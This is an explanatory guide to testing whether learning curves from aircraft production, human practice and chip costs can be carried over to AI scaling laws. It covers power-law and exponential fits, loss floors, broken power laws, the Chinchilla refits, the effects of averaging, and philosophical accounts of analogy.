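# How to check for a shared cause before carrying a learning curve from one field to another

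## Learning curves, scaling laws and what it means for two curves to share a cause

A learning curve is a plot of performance, error or cost against experience or resources. Psychologists drew the first ones. Hermann Ebbinghaus charted his memory for nonsense syllables in 1885, and Bryan and Harter followed people learning telegraph code in 1899. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found a similar curve in the cost of aircraft, and since 2020 AI researchers have published others like it for the errors of language models. On suitable axes, many of these curves are nearly straight and look alike.

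Forecasters use the likeness between the curves because records for aircraft and computer chips go back many decades, while those for large AI models cover only a few years. Using the older curves to fill in the years that the newer one lacks is sound only if the fields have more in common than the shape of their graphs.

### Four families of curve

The simplest case is Wright's, in which the labour needed to build the next aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. If the first aircraft of a type takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. Economists call this an experience curve, or Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by the same fraction with every doubling of cumulative production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested the relation on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict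 technological progress?*. They use the name "Wright's law" partly because it doesn't imply any particular reason why costs fall.

Moore's law has a different horizontal axis, calendar time. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling about once a year. He extended the trend from about 50 components in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. He based it on just five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, a drop of about 37% a year.

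Later writers extended Moore's law to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied this version to 53 technologies, each with its own rate. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that Wright's law and Moore's law can both hold for one product. When output grows exponentially, a forecaster can hardly tell the two laws apart.

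A practice curve plots a person's time or errors on a task against the number of repetitions. The textbook example is a 1959 study of cigar makers by the British psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman, whose history Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019) pieced together in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*. Crossman had data on ten women who operated cigar-making machines and had different amounts of experience. The more cigars a woman had made, the less time she took to make each one, and times were still falling slowly after ten million cigars. Laboratory tasks give similar results. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) sets out to model a task in which a person faces ten lights and ten buttons and presses the buttons that match the lit lights. Response times followed the practice curve for more than 75,000 trials.

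The newest family is the AI scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly as parameters, data or computing power increased, as long as the other two did not limit the improvement. Each point on such a curve is a separate training run, whereas a practice curve usually follows the same learners as they improve.

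*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with over 400 models, most of them larger. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using extra computing power mainly to train bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of computing power as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Developers still use such curves to plan training runs, and *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes the engineer who does so as using "Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft".

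### Power laws, exponentials and floors

That remark is fair as far as the algebra goes. Wright's law, the usual practice curve and the scaling laws are all power laws:

y = A·x^(−a)

Here y is the cost, time or loss, x is the driver (the quantity on the horizontal axis that is held to cause the improvement), A is the value of y when x equals 1, and a is the exponent. Every doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, 2^(−a). Moore's law in its general form is an exponential:

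y = A·e^(−kt)

where t is calendar time and k sets the speed. Now y falls by the same fraction in every equal interval of time.

Power laws and exponentials are easy to confuse, since both fall fast and then slow down. If both start at 100, a power law that loses 20% with every doubling of output falls to 41 by the sixteenth unit, while an exponential that loses 20% every year falls to 3.5 by the sixteenth year.

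Many curves also have a floor, a level that they approach and cannot pass. A worker's hands can move only so fast. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. With a floor the power law becomes y = F + A·x^(−a), and only the part above the floor shrinks. Plotting each form on three sets of axes separates them:

| Form | Both axes linear | Semi-logarithmic (only y logarithmic) | Log-log (both logarithmic) |
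|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Steep fall, then a long tail | Still curved, flattening | Straight line, slope −a |
| Exponential | Steep fall, then a tail close to zero | Straight line, slope −k | Bends downwards ever more steeply |
| Power law with a floor | Steep fall, then level at F | Flattens to level | Nearly straight at first, then flattens to level |

Subtracting the right floor makes the last of these straight again on log-log axes. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a scaling law by both a floor and an exponent, and describes only the excess loss above the floor as a straight line. Researchers can't observe the floor, so they estimate it along with the exponent, and the choice of one shifts the other.

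The floor matters a good deal for a forecast, as the Chinchilla work shows. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with one power-law term for parameters (N), another for training tokens (D), and a floor of 1.69, which they took to be the entropy of natural text, meaning its irreducible unpredictability:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the same formula. They obtained a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, and attributed the difference from the original fit mostly to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. For Chinchilla's own size and data, the original equation with unrounded parameters predicts a loss of 1.92, and the refitted one predicts 1.97. Although these predictions are close, the remaining loss above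 the floor is 0.23 in the original fit and 0.16 in the refit, a difference of almost a third in how much improvement is left.

### What an exponent means in plain numbers

The cut per doubling is 1 − 2^(−a), where a is the exponent. Wright's 20% cut corresponds to an exponent of 0.32, since 2^(−0.32) is 0.80. Kaplan and colleagues found much smaller exponents in their fits, which include no floor.

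| Curve | Exponent | Cut per doubling of the driver | Growth in the driver that halves y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft labour against aircraft built (Wright) | 0.32 | 20% | about 9 times |
| Loss against training data (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 times |
| Loss against parameters (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,000 times |
| Loss against computing power (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.050 | 3.4% | about 1 million times |

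All four rows are straight lines on log-log axes, and without numbers on the axes they might be mistaken for the same phenomenon. When the driver grows a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, the aircraft's labour drops to 11% of its starting value, while the loss on the computing-power curve drops to 71%. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* interprets the small exponents as diminishing returns, with each doubling of model or data reducing the loss by only a few percent. The timing of these reductions depends on how fast the driver grows, which can't be read from the exponent. A driver that doubles every few months can make up for a very shallow slope.

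Comparing percentages of loss with percentages of cost across rows takes some care because loss is a logarithm. Cutting a loss of 2.0 by 3.4% raises the geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 7%. The exponent doesn't measure whether that makes the model noticeably more useful.

### Same shape, same mechanism, common cause

Someone who says that AI "follows the same curve" as an older technology may mean any of three things.

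The weakest claim about two curves is that they have the same shape. Radioactive material decays exponentially, and Moore forecast a roughly exponential fall in the cost of a chip component, but neither curve is useful for predicting the other.

A stronger claim is that the curves share a mechanism, meaning that the same kind of process operates separately in each field. For example, a shipyard and an aircraft factory might never exchange staff or drawings, yet in both, workers find the easy savings first and the hard ones later, and the cost curve flattens. The two curves may have different exponents and start decades apart, but a forecaster who has watched the whole process in the shipyard has still learned something about the factory.

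The third possibility is a common cause, a single factor that affects both curves. Cheaper chips, for example, lower the price of both consumer electronics and training an AI model. Moore expected integrated circuits to bring home computers, automatic controls for cars and electronic wristwatches, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* notes that scholars usually credit improvements in computers to improvements in the chips inside them. A common cause makes the two curves move together, but they need not have similar shapes.

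People often infer the second claim from the first, but this assumes that different mechanisms would produce different curves, and there is good reason to doubt that. Rosenbloom and Newell made the inference openly. They wrote that the power law of practice appears across the full range of human tasks, and that its ubiquity supports "a single common underlying mechanism". Their argument has some force, because a regularity that appears everywhere does call for an explanation, and a single explanation is simpler than many. But Novikov derives curves of indistinguishable shape from three distinct mechanisms, and concludes that an observed curve does not reveal the internal structure of whatever is learning.

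Two learning curves may share a cause even if different equations are fitted to them, just as curves of the same shape may have different causes. Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated a single mechanism, a blind search that keeps any method better than the best so far, and counted how often improvements came as the trials went on. A power law and an exponential each accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

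The hypothesis of a shared mechanism can still be useful. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assume that the costs of 62 technologies follow the same generic process and differ only in its parameters. This lets them pool the data to estimate how wrong a forecast for any one technology is likely to be, which would be hard to estimate from a short series alone. A forecaster would need to establish whether AI belongs in such a pool.

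### Why a forecaster needs to know which claim holds

The shape of a curve may be enough for a short forecast in steady conditions. Trends often continue, and people can extend a straight line by a year or two without a theory to explain it. The shape is less useful for predicting when the line will bend, which is what most people want to know. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of bending at the upper end of trends that spanned more than six orders of magnitude. They knew that loss must level off before it reaches zero, but the straight line gave them no way to predict where. Hoffmann and colleagues later found a slight curvature in the lowest loss attainable for a given amount of computing power, so projections from very small models disagreed with projections from larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, good for the range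 in which someone measured it.

Knowing what causes a trend can help a forecaster predict when it will slow. Kaplan and colleagues also found that returns diminish when either model size or data grows while the other stays fixed. A forecaster who knows this and has an estimate of how much usable text remains can say roughly when a slowdown is due, even if the curve so far is perfectly straight. Causes matter for policy decisions too. Lafond and colleagues note that Wright's law can guide them provided that experience really does bring costs down. If it doesn't, a government that subsidises production to gain experience won't lower costs that way.

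The kind of cause also affects what we can infer from one curve about the other. If two fields share a mechanism, the older one can show how such a process tends to slow, but a halt there does not stop progress in the newer one. If they have a common cause, a halt in one may well coincide with a halt in the other. For example, if chips stop getting cheaper, consumer electronics and AI training lose the same source of savings at the same time. A common cause also means that the curves are not independent evidence. Ten gadgets whose prices all track the price of chips amount to little more than one observation.

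The first step is therefore to state plainly what the comparison is meant to carry over. The second is to check whether both curves have the same shape, and whether each results from experience or only from the passage of time. The third is to test the proposed explanations for production costs, practice times and AI loss against evidence other than the curves. It is reasonable to decide how much of the older curve to carry over to the newer one, and with what margin of error, only after these steps.

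## Stating exactly what the comparison is meant to carry over

A forecaster who says that AI "follows the same curve" as aircraft hasn't yet made a claim that could turn out false. The remark looks right if loss keeps falling, and if loss levels off, the forecaster can reply that experience curves flatten too.

Claims about scale in AI have the same problem. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) address it in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* by separating a weak version of the claim from a strong one. In the weak version, a model's loss on data held back from training falls as a power law of the computing power used to train it. This version can be proven wrong, because the loss might stop falling. In the strong version, new abilities also emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Its supporters don't have to name the abilities or say when they will appear, so no result counts against it.

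Adding numbers makes the weak version even easier to refute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin at one point ask for an exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, and Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 for computing power, which is below that range. Their result is still consistent with the claim that loss follows some power law, but that claim gives a forecaster much less information.

### Five things to write down

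A forecaster should write down the following for both curves:

1. Who or what learns. It may be one worker, a factory, a whole industry or a single model.
2. What each axis measures, with its units. "Performance" could mean hours, dollars, or loss with or without its floor.
3. What stays fixed along the curve, such as the product, the tools or the kind of text.
4. The range that someone has actually observed, preferably counted in doublings.
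5. What the comparison is meant to carry over: the form of the curve, its exponent, how long the trend lasts, the floor, or the response to more investment.

Novikov's definition of learning requires repeated trials under constant external conditions with an unchanging goal. If the conditions change while the learner gains experience, nobody can tell whether the learner improved or the task became easier.

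The possible answers to the fifth item are separate claims, and one may be true even if another is false. The philosopher John Norton describes an example from nuclear physics in *The Material Theory of Induction*. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later compared the model with measurements and found that the energy levels it predicted for excited nuclei were too far apart, but that it gave a good value for the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits.

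### Tokens in place of aircraft

Novikov's remark about tokens in place of aircraft is specific enough to work through. The AI entries in the table come from Kaplan and colleagues, except where noted.

| | Aircraft | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What learns | A factory, with its workers, engineers and managers | A model, which starts afresh in every training run |
| Vertical axis | Labour hours for one aircraft | Loss on text outside the training data |
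| Horizontal axis | Aircraft of that type built so far | Tokens of training data |
| What stays fixed | The type of aircraft, more or less; staff, tools and design details can change | The kind of model and the source of text, because the researchers keep them the same |
| Range | Varies with the order; the first 1,000 aircraft make ten doublings | 22 million to 23 billion tokens, also ten doublings |
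| Exponent | About 1/3 | 0.095 for the whole loss; above the floor, 0.28 (Hoffmann and colleagues) or 0.37 (Besiroglu and colleagues) |

The aircraft exponent was so familiar that the curve was named after it. *An Airframe Production Function*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, refers to the "Minus One-third Curve" or "Eighty Per Cent Curve", where eighty per cent is the share of labour that remains with each doubling. The curve's form was less settled, and twenty years after Wright's paper, Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, was still examining whether a straight line on logarithmic axes described airframe costs accurately.

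Novikov's remark most plainly carries over the form of the curve. Whether the exponent also carries over depends on what the forecaster plotted on the vertical axis. For the whole loss, the two fields' exponents are far apart. For the part above the floor, the two fitted exponents give cuts of about 18% and 23% per doubling, with Wright's 20% in between. This agreement is probably a coincidence, because the fitted exponents describe only the part of the loss that more data can remove, and nobody subtracted a floor from Wright's labour hours.

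The length of the trend and its floor don't carry over. An aircraft run ends when customers stop ordering, which is unrelated to how much text is left to train a language model on. The floor for aircraft depends on how fast a riveter can work, which is unrelated to the unpredictability of English that sets the floor for a language model.

Filling in the items can turn the remark into a claim that could be proved wrong. One such claim is that each doubling of the training tokens, with the same source of text and a large enough model, will cut the loss by the same fraction for ten doublings beyond 23 billion tokens, or up to about 24 trillion. A run of clearly shrinking cuts would refute it. Because loss has a floor, the cuts must shrink eventually. A careful forecaster would therefore make the claim about the loss above the floor and commit to a value for the floor beforehand, because choosing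 it afterwards can make many curved trends look straight.

### One history and many separate runs

The two columns differ mainly in how their points were produced. Each point on a scaling law is a separate training run, so researchers can train the largest model first, repeat a run to see how much the result varies, or change only one input. A factory has to build its aircraft in order and can't repeat its history. Novikov thinks the main thing machine learning can offer the theory of learning is controlled experiments on a learner whose structure is known.

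The difference matters most for the response to investment. When researchers double the tokens and change nothing else, the extra tokens cause any fall in loss that follows. In an aircraft factory, hours per aircraft fell while tools and designs were also changing, and lower costs may have brought in more orders. AI therefore has better evidence on this point despite its shorter record, at least within the range of the experiments. Beyond that range, its evidence is more like the factory's, because a developer's largest model is typically a single very expensive run that differs from the previous one in several ways at once.

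The learner is different too. The people who build the eighth aircraft also built the seventh and remember what went wrong, whereas each model on a scaling curve starts from random parameters and keeps nothing from the one before. The closest thing in AI to Wright's factory is the company that develops the models, whose staff carry better methods from each model to the next. Researchers deliberately exclude that kind of learning from a scaling law by holding the method fixed.

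The remark is more accurate as a description of the planner's job. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that engineers choose a design using small models and little data because they expect its performance to scale. A production manager does much the same when estimating the hours needed to build the hundredth aircraft from the hours spent on the first ten.

### Examples, iterations and resources

Putting "tokens" on the horizontal axis still leaves a choice open. Novikov points out that machine learning researchers use "learning curve" for three different relations, which he separates by their argument, meaning the quantity on the horizontal axis:

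- A curve over examples shows how the error falls as the learner gets more data. It answers the question of how much experience is needed.
- A curve over iterations shows how the error falls as an algorithm keeps working on the same data. It answers the question of how many repetitions are needed.
- A curve over resources is the scaling law, in which a developer decides how much to spend on model size, data and computing power.

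Each aircraft a factory builds brings unfamiliar problems, another repetition of familiar jobs, and another bill, so the number of aircraft built stands in for all three. In machine learning these quantities vary separately, and the same learner can have curves of different forms depending on which one the curve is plotted against.

Novikov's clearest example is an agent that learns by trial and reward. It estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and each time it recomputes the estimates from what it already knows, the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, so the error falls exponentially with the number of iterations. If that fraction is 10%, the error halves about every seven iterations and falls to a thousandth after about 66. But the agent also has to learn what its surroundings are like, and the error in that knowledge falls in proportion to one over the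 square root of the number of real trials, which is a power law. Halving that error takes four times as many trials, and cutting it to a thousandth takes a million times as many. Whether the agent learns exponentially or by a power law therefore depends on whether its learning is measured against iterations or real trials.

The same confusion can spoil a forecast for language models. Suppose a forecaster knows that computing power will grow a thousandfold but applies the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for data, 0.095. The forecast loss would be 52% of its present value, instead of the 71% given by the exponent for computing power, 0.050. Tokens and computing power are easy to mix up because they grow together, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. But if developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend,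 doubling computing power allows only about 41% more tokens.

### Is the price of AI output a closer parallel?

Wright's curve is about the cost of making a product. AI companies also sell a product, and they charge by the million tokens that a model reads or writes. A curve of that price against total tokens served would have a seller, a unit of output and a running total, as the aircraft curve does.

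A learning curve plots cost against cumulative production, but the data so far plot prices against calendar time. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. A million input tokens cost $60 with OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold drop. Plotting these prices against time tests Moore's law in its general form, and the exponential fits loosely. It accounts for 31% of the variation among mid-priced models, 19% among the cheapest and only 3% among the most expensive. Du also groups the models partly by price, so a model that becomes cheaper can drop out of the expensive group, which makes that group's prices look steadier than they are.

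Price is also an unreliable guide to cost. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens for a reasoning model, while OpenAI charged $15. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge as little as DeepSeek if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek's price covered its costs, but according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), some providers with spare capacity sell below marginal cost to win customers.

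*AI Token Futures Market* keeps the product roughly constant, as a fixed type of aircraft would. At the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, the price of a million output tokens fell more than 40-fold, from about $60 in early 2023 to less than $1.50 in early 2025. For Wright's 20% reduction per doubling to account for the whole drop, the cumulative number of tokens served at that level would have had to grow about 95,000-fold in those two years. If it grew by less, either experience lowered the price by more than 20% per doubling or something else lowered it.

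The better industrial parallel would therefore be a provider's own cost per million tokens, at a fixed level of quality, plotted against the total number of tokens it has served. It would still be a single history, with all the difficulties of the aircraft record. It would help predict what AI costs to use, but would be of little help in predicting how good the next model will be.

### When a likeness justifies a prediction

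In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for the familiar system and one for the system in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains that her horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns, and her vertical relations are the connections within each column. In the aircraft column, the vertical relation that matters connects building more aircraft with needing fewer hours for each.

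The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives an example that shows why similarities alone prove little. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody expects lines of the same length to do so.

Hesse therefore set three conditions. The systems must share features that people can observe without a theory, the vertical relations must be causal, and the other system must not be known to lack any essential property of the familiar one. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, for example, but on Hesse's account they had to give up the analogy when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved.

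The tokens example does poorly on the first condition, because two straight lines on logarithmic axes share little besides an equation. This condition may be too strict, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that similarities between equations have often been fruitful in mathematics and physics. The causal condition is harder to avoid. Anyone who wants to learn from the aircraft has to show that building them made the hours fall. Hesse never defined "essential" in the last condition, so it is unclear whether a factory's memory of earlier aircraft counts.

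Norton thinks no general checklist will work. In his view, a particular fact about both systems has to justify the inference, and scientists have to establish that fact by investigation. When Galileo saw bright points ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight on the moon, he inferred mountains, because sunlight casts shadows there in the same way as on Earth. Earth was a convenient comparison, but a head turning in a lamplit room would have served equally well. Nobody has yet established such a fact for aircraft and tokens, so on Norton's view the comparison doesn't justify a forecast.

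Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, replies that an analogy often leads researchers to the shared fact. Nineteenth-century physicists had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks. They still had reason to look for the whole-number ratios between frequencies that the analogy suggested, although the idea eventually failed. This defence justifies investigating a comparison, but a forecaster who wants to use the aircraft record to put numbers on AI's future needs stronger justification.

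Under Bartha's own standard, the person making the comparison must state the connection within the familiar system, and no known difference between the systems may undermine that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a difference a critical disanalogy. Whether a difference is critical depends on the connection. Suppose the forecaster says that hours fall because the same people build one aircraft after another and remember what they learned. Then the fact that every training run starts from scratch is a critical difference, and the comparison fails.

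Suppose instead that hours fall because common problems turn up early and rare ones late, so there is less to learn from each new aircraft. A language model also meets common and rare cases within each run, so starting each run from scratch doesn't weaken the comparison. Novikov bases his general model of learning on a similar idea, though he warns that the mechanisms work and respond to control quite differently in machines and people.

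## Checking that both curves really have the same shape

It makes sense to look for a shared explanation for two learning curves only if both slow down in the same way. Curves that slow down differently can still both look straight on logarithmic axes, because quite different equations can pass close to the same points. A forecaster therefore has to fit rival equations to each data set and see which ones fit badly enough to rule out.

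### Fitting rival forms and holding back the far end

Five curve forms cover most cases. The last is for a score that rises towards a ceiling S and reaches half of S at x = m.

| Form | Equation | Constants to fit | What it implies beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = A·x^(−a) | 2 | The same percentage cut with every doubling, without end |
| Exponential with a floor | y = F + A·e^(−kx) | 3 | Improvement all but stops soon after the curve flattens |
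| Power law with a floor | y = F + A·x^(−a) | 3 | Improvement dwindles over a very long stretch |
| Power law with a floor and one break | Given below | 6 | A new slope after the break |
| S-curve in log x | y = S/(1 + (m/x)^β) | 3 | A slow start, a faster middle, then levelling off |

Any of these forms can fit a short stretch of data closely, and extra constants improve the fit whether or not the form is right. A better test is to set aside the points with the largest x, fit each form to the rest, and compare the errors on the points set aside. Setting points aside at random would make the test too easy, because most of them would lie between points used in the fit. When the horizontal axis is calendar time, this test is called a hindcast.

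Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, ran such a test on image classifiers and language models, fitting each form at smaller scales and scoring it at larger ones. The plain power law gave the best forecast on 2.78% of the image tasks, and the power law with a floor on 4.17%. A broken power law, in which one straight segment bends smoothly into another, was best on 69.44%. On language tasks the figures were 10%, 5% and 75%. On several image tasks the power laws with and without a floor had identical errors, probably because the smaller training runs hadn't flattened enough to reveal a floor and the fit set it to zero.

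The forecaster should also state how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) the data span on each axis. The amount of training data used by Kaplan and colleagues spanned three orders of magnitude, but their fitted loss only about halved over that range, which is a third of one order of magnitude. A gentle bend is hard to see in a line that shallow.

### What a floor does to a straight line

Suppose that loss has a floor of 1.69, and that the part above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.3:

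L = 1.69 + B·x^(−0.3)

On log-log axes, the slope at any point is the percentage change in L for a 1% change in x. Only the part of L above the floor of 1.69 changes with x, so the slope is 0.3 × (L − 1.69)/L, ignoring the minus sign. At a loss of 2.0, the slope is 0.3 × 0.31/2.0, or about 0.05.

| Loss | Part above the floor | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.31 | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
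| 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The underlying exponent is 0.3 in every row, but a straight-line fit gives a different estimate of it depending on which losses the data cover.

The bend in such a curve barely lowers R², the usual measure of fit. For example, suppose five points lie exactly on this curve, evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, and the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.0 as the driver grows about 120-fold. A straight line fitted to the logarithms has an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounts for 98% of the variation. Extending the line over another 120-fold increase gives a loss of 1.30, which is impossible because it is below the floor. The true curve gives 1.76.

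R² is so high because it compares the line's errors with the whole fall in loss, and nearly any falling line accounts for most of a steady fall. Plotting the errors against x shows a pattern that R² alone can't. In this example, the points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as they do when a straight line is fitted to a curve that is levelling off.

### Why published AI exponents differ

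Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor and Hoffmann and colleagues did, which accounts for much of the gap between their exponents. In the Hoffmann formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. If developers divide extra computing power between the two in the best way, that part falls with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15, for computing power. At a loss of 2.5, of which 0.81 is above the floor, the apparent exponent for the whole loss is 0.15 × 0.81/2.5, or about 0.05, which is what Kaplan and colleagues reported. The match is partly luck, since the two teams trained on different text and the floor depends on the text, but exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 can describe much the same improvement.

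The two teams' other disagreement, over how to divide computing power between model size and data, has more mundane causes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews two studies of it. Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to the computation used by a model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the tuning of the training algorithm at each scale. Pearce and Song attributed much of it to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, out of their count of a model's size.

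Even with the same formula and nearly the same data, fitted constants can be much less certain than they look. Using one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with computing power. A value of 0.5 would mean that model size and data should grow equally. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data and got an 80% confidence interval about 50 times as wide. They calculated that the original range would have required some 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

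The error arose in the fitting software. To find the range, Hoffmann and colleagues drew many random resamples of their data and fitted the formula to each. The software averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, so it stopped too soon and every fit stayed close to its starting values. The early stop also affected the main estimate, which implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The refit gave about 20, in line with their other two methods.

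*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered the data from the published graph again and found an interval for the exponent about 0.045 wide, around a central value near 0.50. It reproduced the implausibly narrow range by starting every refit from the values already fitted. The advice to scale size and data together still held, but anyone who had compared the original exponent with one from another field would have trusted its third decimal place without good reason.

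### Power laws with breaks

Adding a floor allows a curve to flatten, but some curves steepen, or flatten and then fall again. The broken power law allows for this. With one break it is

y = F + A·x^(−a)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

On log-log axes, the part above the floor has a slope of −a well before x = d and −(a + c) well after it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and every further break adds three constants. Astrophysicists already used such equations for physical data.

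Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the equation can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a close fit to past data would be weak evidence for it. They rely instead on its forecasts at larger scales, which often needed only a few breaks.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the equation to several inputs, such as model size, data and training steps. On loss data from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, the extended equation's typical error beyond the fitted range was about 0.4%, against 1.7% for the older formula with one term for size and one for data. It gave the best forecast on 60.87% of vision tasks and 88.89% of language tasks. Simplified versions of the same equation, which can approximate the same set of curves, gave the best forecast on all the others. The full version's advantage therefore came from its restrictions on how the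 inputs combine, not from extra flexibility.

A break still cannot be predicted from points far away from it. The 2026 paper tested this on a puzzle in which a small network has to learn which 4 of 40 binary digits determine the answer. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, and then its error drops. The equation predicted the drop if the fitted points came close enough to it. Closeness mattered even in a simulation without random noise, so repeating the early measurements more precisely does not remove the need to measure nearer the break.

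Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that a flat stretch can mean either that a curve has reached its floor or that it hasn't yet begun to fall. They trained a network on artificial curves to produce a range of possible continuations instead of a single line. They built the training examples so that the network never had to predict a new break in a steadily falling curve, because "almost anything could happen". Two curves may therefore have the same shape over the measured range, but a break may appear beyond it in only one of them.

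### How averaging can create a power law

Many published learning curves are averages, and an average can have a shape that none of its members has. Suppose that each person's remaining room for improvement shrinks exponentially, as e^(−rt), where t is the amount of practice and r is that person's rate. Suppose also that the rates vary between people according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative. With shape a and scale b, its density is

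r^(a−1)·e^(−r/b) / (Γ(a)·b^a)

where Γ(a) is a number that depends only on a. To get the group average, multiply e^(−rt) by this density and integrate over all rates from zero to infinity:

average = 1/(Γ(a)·b^a) × ∫ r^(a−1)·e^(−r(t + 1/b)) dr

The integral equals Γ(a)/(t + 1/b)^a. The two Γ(a) terms cancel, and b^a·(t + 1/b)^a is the same as (1 + bt)^a, which leaves

average = (1 + bt)^(−a)

Once bt is much larger than 1, this is very nearly a power law with exponent a, although every person in the group follows an exponential. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the average person's rate is 0.1, and the group compares with a single learner at that rate as follows:

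| Practice (t) | Group average | One exponential with rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

The group slows down because its fast learners soon have little left to gain, so the slow ones account for more and more of what is left to gain. The table also shows why the span of the data matters, since the two columns are indistinguishable at t = 1 but differ by a factor of 2,000 at t = 100.

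*Power laws of learning and forgetting* recommends the same equation with b = 1 for a different reason. A plain power law with a negative exponent exceeds 1 when t is small, which is impossible for a probability. Adding 1 to t prevents this.

The calculation also applies to aircraft production and AI models. The labour hours for one aircraft are a sum over many separate jobs, and a model's loss is an average over all the tokens it predicts. If the components improve exponentially at widely varying rates, the sum and the average can both approximate power laws. Showing that this happens in AI would take evidence about how models learn, but the possibility already weakens the argument that curves with the same shape have the same cause. Two power laws might match because both combine parts that improve at very different rates, even if those parts improve for unrelated reasons.

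### The dispute over practice curves

Psychologists have argued over this problem for decades. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom collected practice data from tasks as different as making cigars and reading inverted text, and concluded that improvement follows a power law. They later explained it by chunking, the storing of larger and larger patterns.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort replied in 2000 with *The Power Law Repealed*. They fitted power laws and exponentials to 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 7,910 separate learning series from 475 people. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set, and averaging shifted the results towards the power law. Heathcote and Mewhort had already noted in 1995 that most power-law fits left out a floor, the level well above zero where response times settle. Leaving it out favours the power law, because a power law's long tail can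 pass for a floor, while an exponential without one drops towards zero too quickly.

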